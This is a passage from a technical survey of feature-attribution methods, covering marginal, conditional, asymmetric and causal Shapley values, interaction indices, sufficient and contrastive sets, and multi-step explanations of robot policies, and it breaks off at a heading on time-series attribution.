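Off-distribution inputs, which the data would never or hardly ever produce, also create a security problem. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model's owner can exploit them. The owner combines three parts:

1. a biased model, which decides by a sensitive feature such as race;
2. a harmless model, which decides by an unrelated feature;
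3. a detector that estimates whether an input is real or comes from an explanation method.

The combined system uses the biased model for data about real people and the harmless model for artificial inputs. LIME and SHAP test the system mostly on artificial inputs, so they can give the harmless feature a high score and the sensitive feature a low one while decisions about real people remain biased. One of the data sets was COMPAS, a collection of criminal defendants' records widely used to study bias in predictions of reoffending. *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt to defend against the attack, reproduces the original plots of how often each feature ranks among the top three for each classifier.

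The attack works only because the detector can tell the artificial inputs from real ones, so an auditor who uses marginal values may miss a model that hides its bias. Good conditional draws would leave the detector little to detect. But conditional values can wrongly suggest that a model reads race, because a model that never reads it can still get a non-zero conditional score for it if race is correlated with something the model does read, such as a postcode.

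### Putting causes first: asymmetric Shapley values

A conditional value splits credit between correlated features regardless of why they are correlated. Often we know at least part of the reason. Suppose the robot in the log drives to the door whenever it has the key and never otherwise, so has-key causes at-door.

Frye and colleagues use such knowledge by changing the average over orders of arrival. *Asymmetric Shapley values* replace the equal weights of 1/n! with any weights w(π) that add up to 1:

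φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) · [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ],

where Pᵢ(π) is again the set of features that arrive before i. In the usual version, only orders in which known causes come before their effects have any weight. The values still satisfy efficiency, linearity and nullity, but give up symmetry. Frye and colleagues defend this by pointing to a feature that fully determines another. The two carry identical information, so symmetry forces an even split, although one might want to give all the credit to the cause.

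For the robot, only the order "has-key, then at-door" remains. Frye and colleagues use the conditional characteristic function, so has-key gets v(key) − v(∅) = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and at-door gets v(both) − v(key) = 0. These scores, (1/2, 0), are for the policy that reads only has-key, but the policy that reads only at-door gives the same scores because having the key brought the robot to the door.

In the census experiment, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy. That is a larger contribution than it may seem, because always predicting the more common class would already be 76% accurate. Sex helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and its asymmetric value includes what it contributes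 through those features.

Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women got in, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. They put department before gender, so gender got credit only for what department didn't explain, and its score was zero. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that were missing from the data. The admission rates were similar, at 64% and 36%, but gender now had a non-zero score. The test relies on a judgement, which can't be made from the data alone, that the choice of department is a fair influence on admission.

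### Using interventions: causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the characteristic function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues use the same notation as Heskes and colleagues, but for an intervention on the program's inputs rather than in the world. In the world, giving the robot the key makes it go to the door, but carrying it to the door does not give it the key.

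For the policy that reads only at-door, v is 1/2 with nothing known. It rises to 1 if the robot gets the key, because the robot then goes to the door, or if someone puts the robot at the door. Each fact's causal Shapley value is therefore 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4. For the policy that reads only has-key, putting the robot at the door leaves v at 1/2, so the values are 1/2 for has-key and 0 for at-door.

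Causal Shapley values can also separate direct effects from indirect ones, whereas marginal values contain only direct effects. A feature's direct effect is the change in output when the feature takes its value and the distribution of the unknown features stays the same. Its indirect effect is the further change in output when that distribution also changes in response. If the policy reads only at-door, the key's 1/4 is entirely indirect and the door's 1/4 is entirely direct.

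Causal values depend on what causes the correlation as well as on the logged data. Suppose a dispatcher's order causes the robot both to take a key and to go to the door, and neither action causes the other. Giving the robot a key then doesn't change its position. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal values equal marginal ones when hidden common causes explain all the dependence between features, and equal conditional ones when the features all influence each other.

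| Type of value | Policy reads only has-key | Policy reads only at-door |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Asymmetric, key first | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Causal, key causes position | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Causal, common cause | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |

Heskes and colleagues tested the idea on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, which had nearly the same temperature (13 and 13.27 °C) and similar predictions (6,117 and 6,241 rentals). Marginal values explained both predictions similarly, mainly by temperature, even though 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values emphasized mostly the season, while causal values credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but say user studies would have to confirm that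 practitioners agree.

A third method, Shapley Flow, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg introduced in 2021, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of the features. If the policy reads only at-door, the credit of 1/2 flows along a single path from has-key to at-door to the output, so both arrows carry the full 1/2. If the policy reads only has-key, the arrow from has-key to the output carries 1/2 and the arrow from has-key to at-door carries 0. Shapley Flow therefore distinguishes the two policies, which receive the same asymmetric values. But the user has to supply the graph and read one number per arrow.

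### An arrow with no strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when someone adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Their example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent fair coins and the output being explained is 1, each input gets 1/4. Adding an arrow with zero causal strength from the first input to the second changes neither the data nor the model, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second. The marginal, conditional and symmetric causal values do not change.

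The unlock rule behaves similarly. When has-key and at-door are independent coin tosses, each gets a score of 3/8. If has-key must come first, it gets v(key) − v(∅) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and at-door gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If at-door must come first, the scores swap. Whichever fact comes second gets more credit, although both play the same role in the rule.

The jump matters because people are often unsure whether a weak causal link exists. Heskes and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks at each of several causal strengths and found the same jump at zero. They still see a use for asymmetric values when the causes follow a clear order in time, since some psychological theories suggest that people then give most of the credit to the root cause.

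### Computing asymmetric values

Leaving out orders can also make the computation easier. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies naive Bayes distributions, in which one feature influences all the others and the others are independent once it is known. Computing ordinary conditional Shapley values exactly is intractable for these distributions, even when the model uses just one feature. The paper proves that asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time for any family of models, such as decision trees, whose ordinary Shapley values are tractable when features are independent. This is possible because the feature that influences the others always comes first in the order, and the remaining features can then be treated as independent.

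For other causal graphs, the method groups together orders in which the same features come before a given feature, because its contribution depends on which features came before it but not on their order. With one root cause and ten effects, there are 10! = 3,628,800 permitted orders. But only the root and some subset of the other nine effects can come before any given effect, which leaves 2⁹ = 512 cases. On a benchmark network called Child, this reduced 7.41 × 10¹¹ orders to an average of about 2,003 cases per feature, and the program found all of them in less than a second.

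The exact algorithm requires a causal graph that is a tree with a single root. For other graphs, Companeetz and colleagues sample the permitted orders. With 1,000 samples on Child, the average relative error was around 8%, and relative errors were largest for values close to zero. Large, dense graphs remain difficult. The researchers also caution that the arrows in a network of probabilities need not be causal, a problem that a faster algorithm doesn't fix.

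### Scoring correlated features as a group

Another option is to score correlated features as a group. If has-key and at-door count as one player, the pair gets 1/2 under both the marginal and the conditional method, for all four policies. More generally, if the groups are independent of each other, conditioning on some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others, so v_marg equals v_cond for every set of groups. This requires drawing features jointly, because separate draws would break the dependence within groups.

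Aas and colleagues compute a value for each feature and then combine the values of dependent features. *groupShapley* (2021) treats each group as a single player from the start, which can give a different result. Suppose unlocking requires has-key, at-door and light-on, and all three are false in the background. If each fact is scored separately, each gets 1/3, so has-key and at-door have a combined score of 2/3. If the pair is treated as one player alongside light-on, it gets 1/2. A report should therefore state which method it used.

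Grouping features also saves time, because seven features have 128 subsets and three groups have only 8. Words, pixels or time segments can be grouped in the same way. But a group score can't show which member of the group the model uses, and that was the question about the policy with the broken sensor.

### Estimating conditional values in practice

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional formulation as standard in Shapley-based explanation, but Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, report that almost all packages compute only marginal values. Marginal values are much simpler to compute, because the program can insert values from the training data as they are. Computing conditional values requires a distribution for every subset of features, and these distributions are usually unknown. Jullum and colleagues also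 report that TreeSHAP's estimates of conditional averages are often severely biased.

Their own package, shapr, offers several ways to estimate v_cond:

- Counting works when all features are categorical. For the robot, the program takes the records with at-door true and counts how many also have has-key true.
- The empirical method gives more weight to training records that resemble the input on the known features.
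- The Gaussian method fits a multivariate bell curve, for which the conditional distributions have a simple formula. A related version, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the bell curve only for the dependence.
- Conditional inference trees sort the training records by the known features, and the program draws the unknown ones from the matching leaf.
- A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to fill in hidden features, covers all subsets with one model.
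- Regression skips the draws and predicts the model's output directly from the known features.

To choose among methods for estimating v(S), shapr averages the squared difference between the model's output f(x) and each method's estimate over many subsets and inputs. The true conditional function would minimize this error, so a lower error points to a better estimate. The minimum is unknown, so the error can be used to rank the methods but not to measure how close the best one is to the true function. On the Washington bicycle data, conditional inference trees had a clearly lower error than the independence assumption. Like the simulations by Aas and colleagues, this test compares estimates of v_cond and can't settle whether v_cond is the right target.

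Version 1.0.8 also computes group, asymmetric and causal values. A Python wrapper, shaprpy, offers most of the same functions. For causal values, the user specifies the causal order of the features and whether hidden common causes affect features at the same level. In the bicycle example, the long-term trend comes first, then two season variables, then four weather variables. Only 20 of the 128 subsets respect this order, so asymmetric values need far fewer evaluations.

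Even a good estimate of the conditional distribution describes only the population that the data came from. If the policy being explained generated that data, changing the policy also changes the distribution.

### A causal order is not a plan

Asymmetric values don't explain why the robot fetched the key first. They can put has-key before at-door, but this orders only the facts in a calculation about a single moment, not the robot's actions.

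In the planning task, has-key and at-door are separate preconditions of unlock, and neither causes the other. The action go-to-door requires only at-start, so the robot can drive to the door without the key, as it does at the beginning of the detour. The arrow from has-key to at-door in the example came from how the robot usually behaved in one log.

The robot fetches the key before driving off because it would otherwise have to come back for it, but the state at the moment of unlocking no longer shows this. An asymmetric value of (1/2, 0) for that state would be the same if the robot had gone to the door first and then returned for the key.

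## Joint preconditions: interactions and sufficient sets of facts

An action needs all of its preconditions. To unlock a door with a key, for example, a robot must be at the door and have the key. A backup makes either of two facts sufficient, so a robot that has both the key and the keypad code could lose one and still get in. Additive attribution methods often give the facts the same scores in both cases.

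### "Both are needed" and "either is enough"

One controller unlocks by the rule has-key AND at-door, as before. A second controller works at a door with a keypad and unlocks by the rule has-key OR has-code. Both facts in each rule are true now, and both controllers output 1.

If all facts are false in the background, two facts get the same Shapley values whether the rule joins them with AND or OR. Adding the second fact raises the output from 0 to 1 under AND, and adding the first does so under OR. Each fact comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each gets 1/2 under both rules.

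| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all-false background | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LIME slopes, equal weights | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LIME intercept, equal weights | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| LIME slopes, each missing fact halves the weight | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley values, fair coins | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| Output after one fact becomes false | 0 | 1 |

The OR column follows from the AND column because (a OR b) = a + b − (a AND b) when facts a and b are each 0 or 1, and the Shapley values and least-squares slopes of a sum are the sums of those for its terms. The slope for a is 1 in a model that outputs a alone and 0 in one that outputs b alone. Subtracting the AND slope gives an OR slope of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 with equal weights and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 with the closeness weights.

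Some settings separate the rules. As LIME's kernel narrows, the slopes approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR. If each fact is independently true with probability 1/2, the scores are smaller for OR, because the OR controller unlocks for three quarters of random inputs, which leaves only 1/4 to divide between the facts. But the size of the scores alone doesn't identify the rule, because it also depends on that probability. If the probability is p, AND gives each fact (1 − p²)/2. At p ≈ 0.87 this is 1/8, the same score that OR gives at p = 1/2.

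### Interaction indices

An *interaction index* scores a group of features for what they do together beyond what they do separately. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give the building block, the discrete derivative of the characteristic function v. For a group S and a set T of other features that are already known, it is

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} · v(T ∪ L).

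For a pair this becomes

Δᵢⱼ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

With the all-false background and nothing else known, AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 and OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive term means the facts complement each other, and a negative term means one can replace the other. With fair coins, the terms shrink to +1/4 and −1/4.

With more than two features, the derivative can depend on T, so an index has to average over the possible sets. The Shapley interaction index does this much as the Shapley value does:

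Iᵢⱼ = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ v(T).

Its single-feature terms are the ordinary Shapley values. For AND the terms are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and +1, which add up to 2 although the output is 1. The Shapley-Taylor index restores the correct total. If it stops at pairs, a single feature gets only what it adds alone, v({i}) − v(∅), and a pair gets

(2/n) Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i,j}} Δᵢⱼ v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|).

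AND then has the terms 0, 0 and +1, and OR has 1, 1 and −1.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) treats the terms as regression coefficients, as KernelSHAP does for single features. It fits a model with single-feature and pair terms to v on all subsets, using KernelSHAP's weights. The paper proves it is the only regression-based index that satisfies Shapley's four axioms when they are extended to groups of features. Without pair terms, the regression gives the ordinary Shapley values.

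The indices can disagree when more features interact than they have terms for. Suppose a vault opens only if the robot has the key, has a badge and is at the door, and all three facts are false in the background. No two of these facts open the vault without the third, but an index that stops at pairs has to assign the three-way effect to pairs or single facts.

| Index | Each single fact | Each pair | Sum of all terms |
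|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap's terms fit v better than Shapley-Taylor's, although −1/6 looks odd for a fact that the vault requires. If we use the terms to predict v for the six sets with one or two facts, where the true value is always 0, the squared errors sum to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. An index with a triple term would describe the vault exactly, giving 1 to the triple and 0 to every other term.

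The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the size of the group. A set of n features has C(n, k) groups of size k, so the 147 numbers of a Door Key grid have 10,731 pairs and 518,665 triples. A planning action with four preconditions would need terms for groups of four.

Interaction terms also depend on the background. If the background robot has the key but is not at the door, the interaction term for the AND rule is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, so it doesn't show that both facts are required. In the log where has-key and at-door were always equal, the policies "has the key and is at the door" and "has the key or is at the door" had the same marginal Shapley values. Their marginal interaction terms differ, with +1/2 for the "and" policy and −1/2 for the "or" policy. The conditional terms are −1/2 for both, because in the log knowing either fact tells you the other.

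### What one can infer from additive scores

The AND and OR controllers have the same scores against the all-false background, but only the AND controller would stop if the robot lost the key. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for continuous inputs. They consider someone who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the model behaves when that feature changes slightly, such as whether the output rises or falls.

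Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a controller sets a robot's speed from its battery charge alone. The speed is 0.2 metres per second at the background, an empty battery, and 0.6 at the input, half charge. Because charge is the only feature, completeness gives it the whole difference, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. One controller may speed the robot up just above half charge and another may slow it down, but the score is 0.4 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can build the model as a sum.

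They state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the test's guaranteed rates of correct answers for models with and without the behaviour in question. For any test that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

The proof requires some background data outside the small range of changes under study. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, such as moderately sized neural networks. The result does not hold for linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

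The guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, but training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways. First, they consider the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, for certain backgrounds, the sign of the score is wrong for between 25% and 50% of these models. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at finding features that hardly matter. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images.

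A defender of SHAP could also reply that a score compares the input with a background and was never meant to predict the effects of small changes. That seems right, but people use scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For the robot, a single query with has-key set to false is enough to show whether the controller still unlocks.

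Correlated features cause a different problem for rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under collinearity, where features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The core of the proof takes four lines and has been checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The earlier policies that read only has-key or only at-door show why. A faithful ranking must put a different fact first for each policy, so it changes between equally good models and is not stable. Stability requires ranking the two facts as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

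### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Instead of dividing credit, one can ask which facts guarantee the decision. Let v now be the input to explain, with value vᵢ for feature i. A set X of features is a *sufficient set* if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. A sufficient set is *minimum* if no other sufficient set has fewer features.

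A *contrastive set* Y answers the opposite question, namely which features could change the decision. It requires that

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

These sets separate the two rules without a background or a weighting.

| Rule, with both facts true | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| has-key AND at-door | {has-key, at-door} | {has-key}, {at-door} |
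| has-key OR has-code | {has-key}, {has-code} | {has-key, has-code} |

The table also shows a duality between sufficient and contrastive sets. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every set in a collection. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. A sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive set, because otherwise all the features in some contrastive set would be free to vary, and together they could change the decision.

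*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a three-feature function that we can turn into a door rule. If the door has a keyhole, the robot needs the key; otherwise it needs the code. When all three facts are true, the minimal sufficient sets are {keyhole, has-key} and {has-key, has-code}. The second is sufficient because a robot with both can open either kind of door. The minimal contrastive sets are {has-key} and {keyhole, has-code}. Each shares a member with both sufficient sets, as the duality requires.

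Sufficient sets depend on which inputs count as possible, much as SHAP values do. If we allow only inputs from the log, where has-key and at-door are always equal, then {has-key} is sufficient for all four policies that fit the log, including the one that depends only on at-door. If we allow every combination of facts, a sufficient set must also guarantee the policy's output in impossible states, such as one where the robot is in two places at once.

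### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Suppose the door has a keyhole and the robot has the code but no key. It can't unlock the door, and the only minimal sufficient set for this outcome is {keyhole, no key}, so the code is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of facts are equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/4 for the keyhole, −3/8 for the missing key and +1/8 for the code. The code's value is positive because the code would unlock a door without a keyhole.

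An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree with four features that can be read as an alarm. The alarm sounds if it is not muted and exactly one of three sensors is active. In this case it is not muted, but no sensor is active, so it is silent. The three inactive sensors guarantee silence whether or not the alarm is muted, so the mute switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has a Shapley value of about +0.17, and each sensor has about −0.12.

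Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four true-or-false features on all 16 inputs. The shares of cases below are calculated from their counts.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all function-input cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
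| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Each function has 16 chances to show the problem, so the right-hand column better indicates how often a user would meet it. The problem does not disappear with more features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four up, there are functions in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not.

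These results assume true-or-false features and equally likely inputs. They also define importance as membership in a minimal sufficient set, a definition that a defender of SHAP can reject. The mute switch scores +0.17 because the alarm sounds for 3/8 of unmuted inputs, compared with 3/16 of all inputs. That score is correct as a statement about the average output. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the switch plays no role in keeping the alarm silent or in changing the outcome, so it is the wrong feature to check first. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they are answering different questions. Sufficient and contrastive sets are the better guide for someone who wants to know what would have to change before the alarm sounds.

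The critics have since revised part of their position. In 2023 they called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) puts the blame solely on the characteristic function. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep the Shapley formula and replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise.

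For the silent alarm, each sensor now gets 1/3 and the mute switch gets 0. Under this definition, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. But AND and OR both still give (1/2, 1/2). Only the pair is sufficient under AND, while either fact alone is sufficient under OR, so the two games are the same as with the all-false background.

The dispute extends beyond true-or-false outputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues give a function of two features with f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 1 + 2α and f(0, 0) = 1 − 6α. At (1, 1) the first feature alone guarantees the output, but its usual SHAP score is 0, while the second feature's is α, which can be arbitrarily large. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar examples with continuous inputs and smooth models.

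They also compared the SHAP program with nuSHAP, their program for the new scores, on eleven data sets. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the average overlap between the two programs' top-five lists ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower data. A low overlap confirms that the two scores measure different things, but it can't establish which one a user needs. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its guarantee doesn't extend beyond that sample.

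### Sufficient sets over several steps

A policy's decisions are linked, because each action helps determine the next state. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, include this link in the definition. Their system has states, actions and a *transition relation* T, where T(s, a, s′) holds if action a can lead from state s to state s′. A neural network N chooses the actions. For a run through states s₁, …, s_k with actions a₁, …, a_k, an explanation is a list of feature sets (E₁, …, E_k), one per step, such that

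for all states x₁, …, x_k: if T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) holds at every step before the last, and each xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on the features in Eᵢ, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ at every step.

Without T, this would be k separate explanations, because only through T can a fact fixed at one step determine facts at later steps.

Their toy network has three inputs that are 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first two inputs together form a minimal sufficient set. The third input alone forms another, which is the minimum because it has only one input. The run has two steps, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), with the same action at both. The transition relation requires only that the third input keep its value. Explaining each step separately fixes the third input at both steps, which gives ({third}, {third}). But fixing it at the first step already fixes it at the second, so ({third}, ∅) is enough.

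The robot's key works in the same way. Suppose a policy drives to the door if has-key and at-start are true, and unlocks it if has-key and at-door are true. Explaining the two steps separately takes four facts. If the explanation also uses the transition between the steps, has-key and at-start at the first step are enough, because the robot then drives to the door and still has the key when it arrives. This links the later action to earlier facts, but it doesn't give the key's purpose. In a fully deterministic environment, the complete first state determines every later action, whatever the actions are for.

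### Computing explanations step by step

Bassan and colleagues use a verifier, a program that either proves that no allowed input changes the network's action or returns an input that does. The direct approach copies the network k times, connects the copies by the transition relation and treats the result as one large model. Verification is NP-complete, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

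Their incremental algorithm needs only one copy per query:

1. Fix all features at all steps to their recorded values.
2. At the first step, free one feature and ask the verifier whether the first action can now change. If it can, fix the feature again; if not, leave it free. Repeat for every feature.
3. Go to the next step and do the same, with the earlier choices and the transitions as constraints.
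4. Continue to the last step.

One copy is enough because everything after the current step is still fixed. If freeing a feature changes any action, it must change the current one first, so the verifier can ignore the later steps. In the toy example, the algorithm can reduce the first step to {third} and then free everything at the second step.

The result is minimal but depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free inputs. If it frees the third input first, it ends up with the first two inputs at step one. To find a minimum explanation, Bassan and colleagues use the duality with contrastive sets. They look for changes that would alter the action at a single step, then search backwards to see whether earlier states allow them. For the robot, losing the key would change the unlocking step, but the key can't vanish while the robot drives. The change is possible only if has-key is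 also false at the step before, so the contrastive set has to include both steps. If no earlier state allows a change, the algorithm discards it. A minimum hitting set of the remaining contrastive sets is a minimum explanation.

### Results on GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues tested these methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves through a 10 × 10 grid and receives eight inputs: its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and four obstacle readings. In TurtleBot, a wheeled robot receives seven distance readings plus the angle and distance to its target. The networks were small, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two of 32 for TurtleBot. The researchers took 100 runs of each task and counted every initial stretch of a run as a separate case, which gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step.

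| Goal and method | GridWorld: average size | Solved | Average time | TurtleBot: average size | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, all steps at once | 33 | 98% | 304 s | 6 | 91.2% | 1,084 s |
| Minimal, each step separately | 34 | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 | 100% | 1 s |
| Minimal, incremental | 18 | 99.7% | 1 s | 6 | 97.1% | 764 s |
| Minimum, all steps at once | 14 | 29.8% | 405 s | 6 | 27.1% | 2,228 s |
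| Minimum, each step separately | 35 | 98.3% | 4 s | 17 | 100% | 77 s |
| Minimum, incremental | 7 | 17.9% | 1,396 s | 6 | 28.8% | 637 s |
| Minimum, backwards search | 7 | 99.7% | 39 s | 5 | 96.8% | 267 s |

Sizes and times are averages over the cases that finished in time, so the rows cover different cases. This matters most for the two minimum methods that timed out on more than 70% of cases. The comparison between explaining each step separately and searching backwards is sounder, because both solved nearly all cases. On GridWorld, using the transitions cut the average from 35 features to 7. (The methods that work on each step separately find a minimal or minimum set for every step, but the combined set need not be either.)

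In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 feature values were enough to determine the whole path. These were some of the agent's location inputs at the start and one reading at the sixth step. On TurtleBot, the transitions help because a 30-degree turn shifts the distance readings by one position, so most readings at one step reappear at the next.

Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP. They used each method to select as many features as their own explanation contained, then checked whether the selected set was sufficient.

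| Share of sufficient sets | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, GridWorld | 15% | 1% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, GridWorld | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, TurtleBot | 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0 |
| SHAP, TurtleBot | 23% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The test is strict, because LIME and SHAP rank features by influence and don't guarantee that the top ones are sufficient. It also allows no spare features, so one wrong choice is enough to fail. It would be useful to know how many more top-ranked features each method needs before the set becomes sufficient. Still, the results are a good reason not to read the top few features of a LIME or SHAP ranking as the facts that made the agent act.

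### How far formal explanations scale

Recent methods can compute sufficient sets for larger networks, mostly by not requiring the sets to be exactly minimal. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a smaller, simplified network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. Such a set may contain more features than necessary, so the method gradually refines the simplified network. Scalability remains a major challenge, according to the paper.

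*FAME* (2026) uses abstract interpretation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs instead of exact results. It produced sufficient sets for a ResNet, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour images, where exact methods become intractable. Its explanations were smaller and faster to compute than those of VERIX+, an earlier method. It can also bound how far an explanation is from a truly minimal one.

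Both papers explain single decisions. Explaining a run of k steps involves k times as many features and also requires a correct transition relation. Neither is an obstacle for the parcel robot. Its state consists of seven true-or-false facts, so a program can check any candidate set at one step by trying at most 128 states. Explaining a policy that reads the 147 numbers of the Door Key grid would require a verifier and a formal description of how those numbers change when the agent moves.

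## Order: attributing a prediction to time steps and positions

A model that predicts from a recorded sequence receives every feature once per time step. If the robot's log holds seven facts at each of 100 steps, the model has 700 inputs, and an explanation may have to cover when a fact mattered as well as which fact did. Anyone applying the Shapley formula to such a model must first decide what counts as a player and what it means to remove one.

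### Choosing the players

| Player | What the method removes together | Players in the robot's log |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | one fact at all steps | 7 |
| Time step, or event | all facts at one step | 100 |
| Cell | one fact at one step | 700 |
| Segment | all facts over a stretch of steps | 10, if each segment has ten steps |

Scores for one kind of player can't be calculated from scores for another. For example, the 100 cell scores of has-key don't necessarily add up to the score has-key gets as a single player, for the same reason that scoring features as a group can change their total.

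### Removing a step

Deleting a step shifts every later step one position earlier, which mixes the effect of losing the step with the effect of moving the others. Most methods instead keep the position and fill it with a substitute, such as zeros, the average of the training data or a special mask token. The substitute can create off-distribution inputs, as with marginal Shapley values.

A third option is to generate a plausible replacement. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for heartbeats in an electrocardiogram. Its players are named regions of the beat, such as the sharp spike from the ventricles, and a generator redraws an absent region so that the signal still looks like a heartbeat.

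Menadjiev and colleagues also show how much the removal method affects comparisons between explainers. They measure quality by the correlation between the players' scores and the change in the model's output when each player is removed. On one synthetic data set, GRAIL reached 0.87 when the test used generated replacements and −0.18 when it used unrealistic ones, while Integrated Gradients scored −0.29 and 0.57. A method tends to do well when the test removes evidence the way the method does. Generated replacements also depend on the generator, and theirs gave inaccurate uncertainty estimates on the data where GRAIL scored best.

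### TimeSHAP

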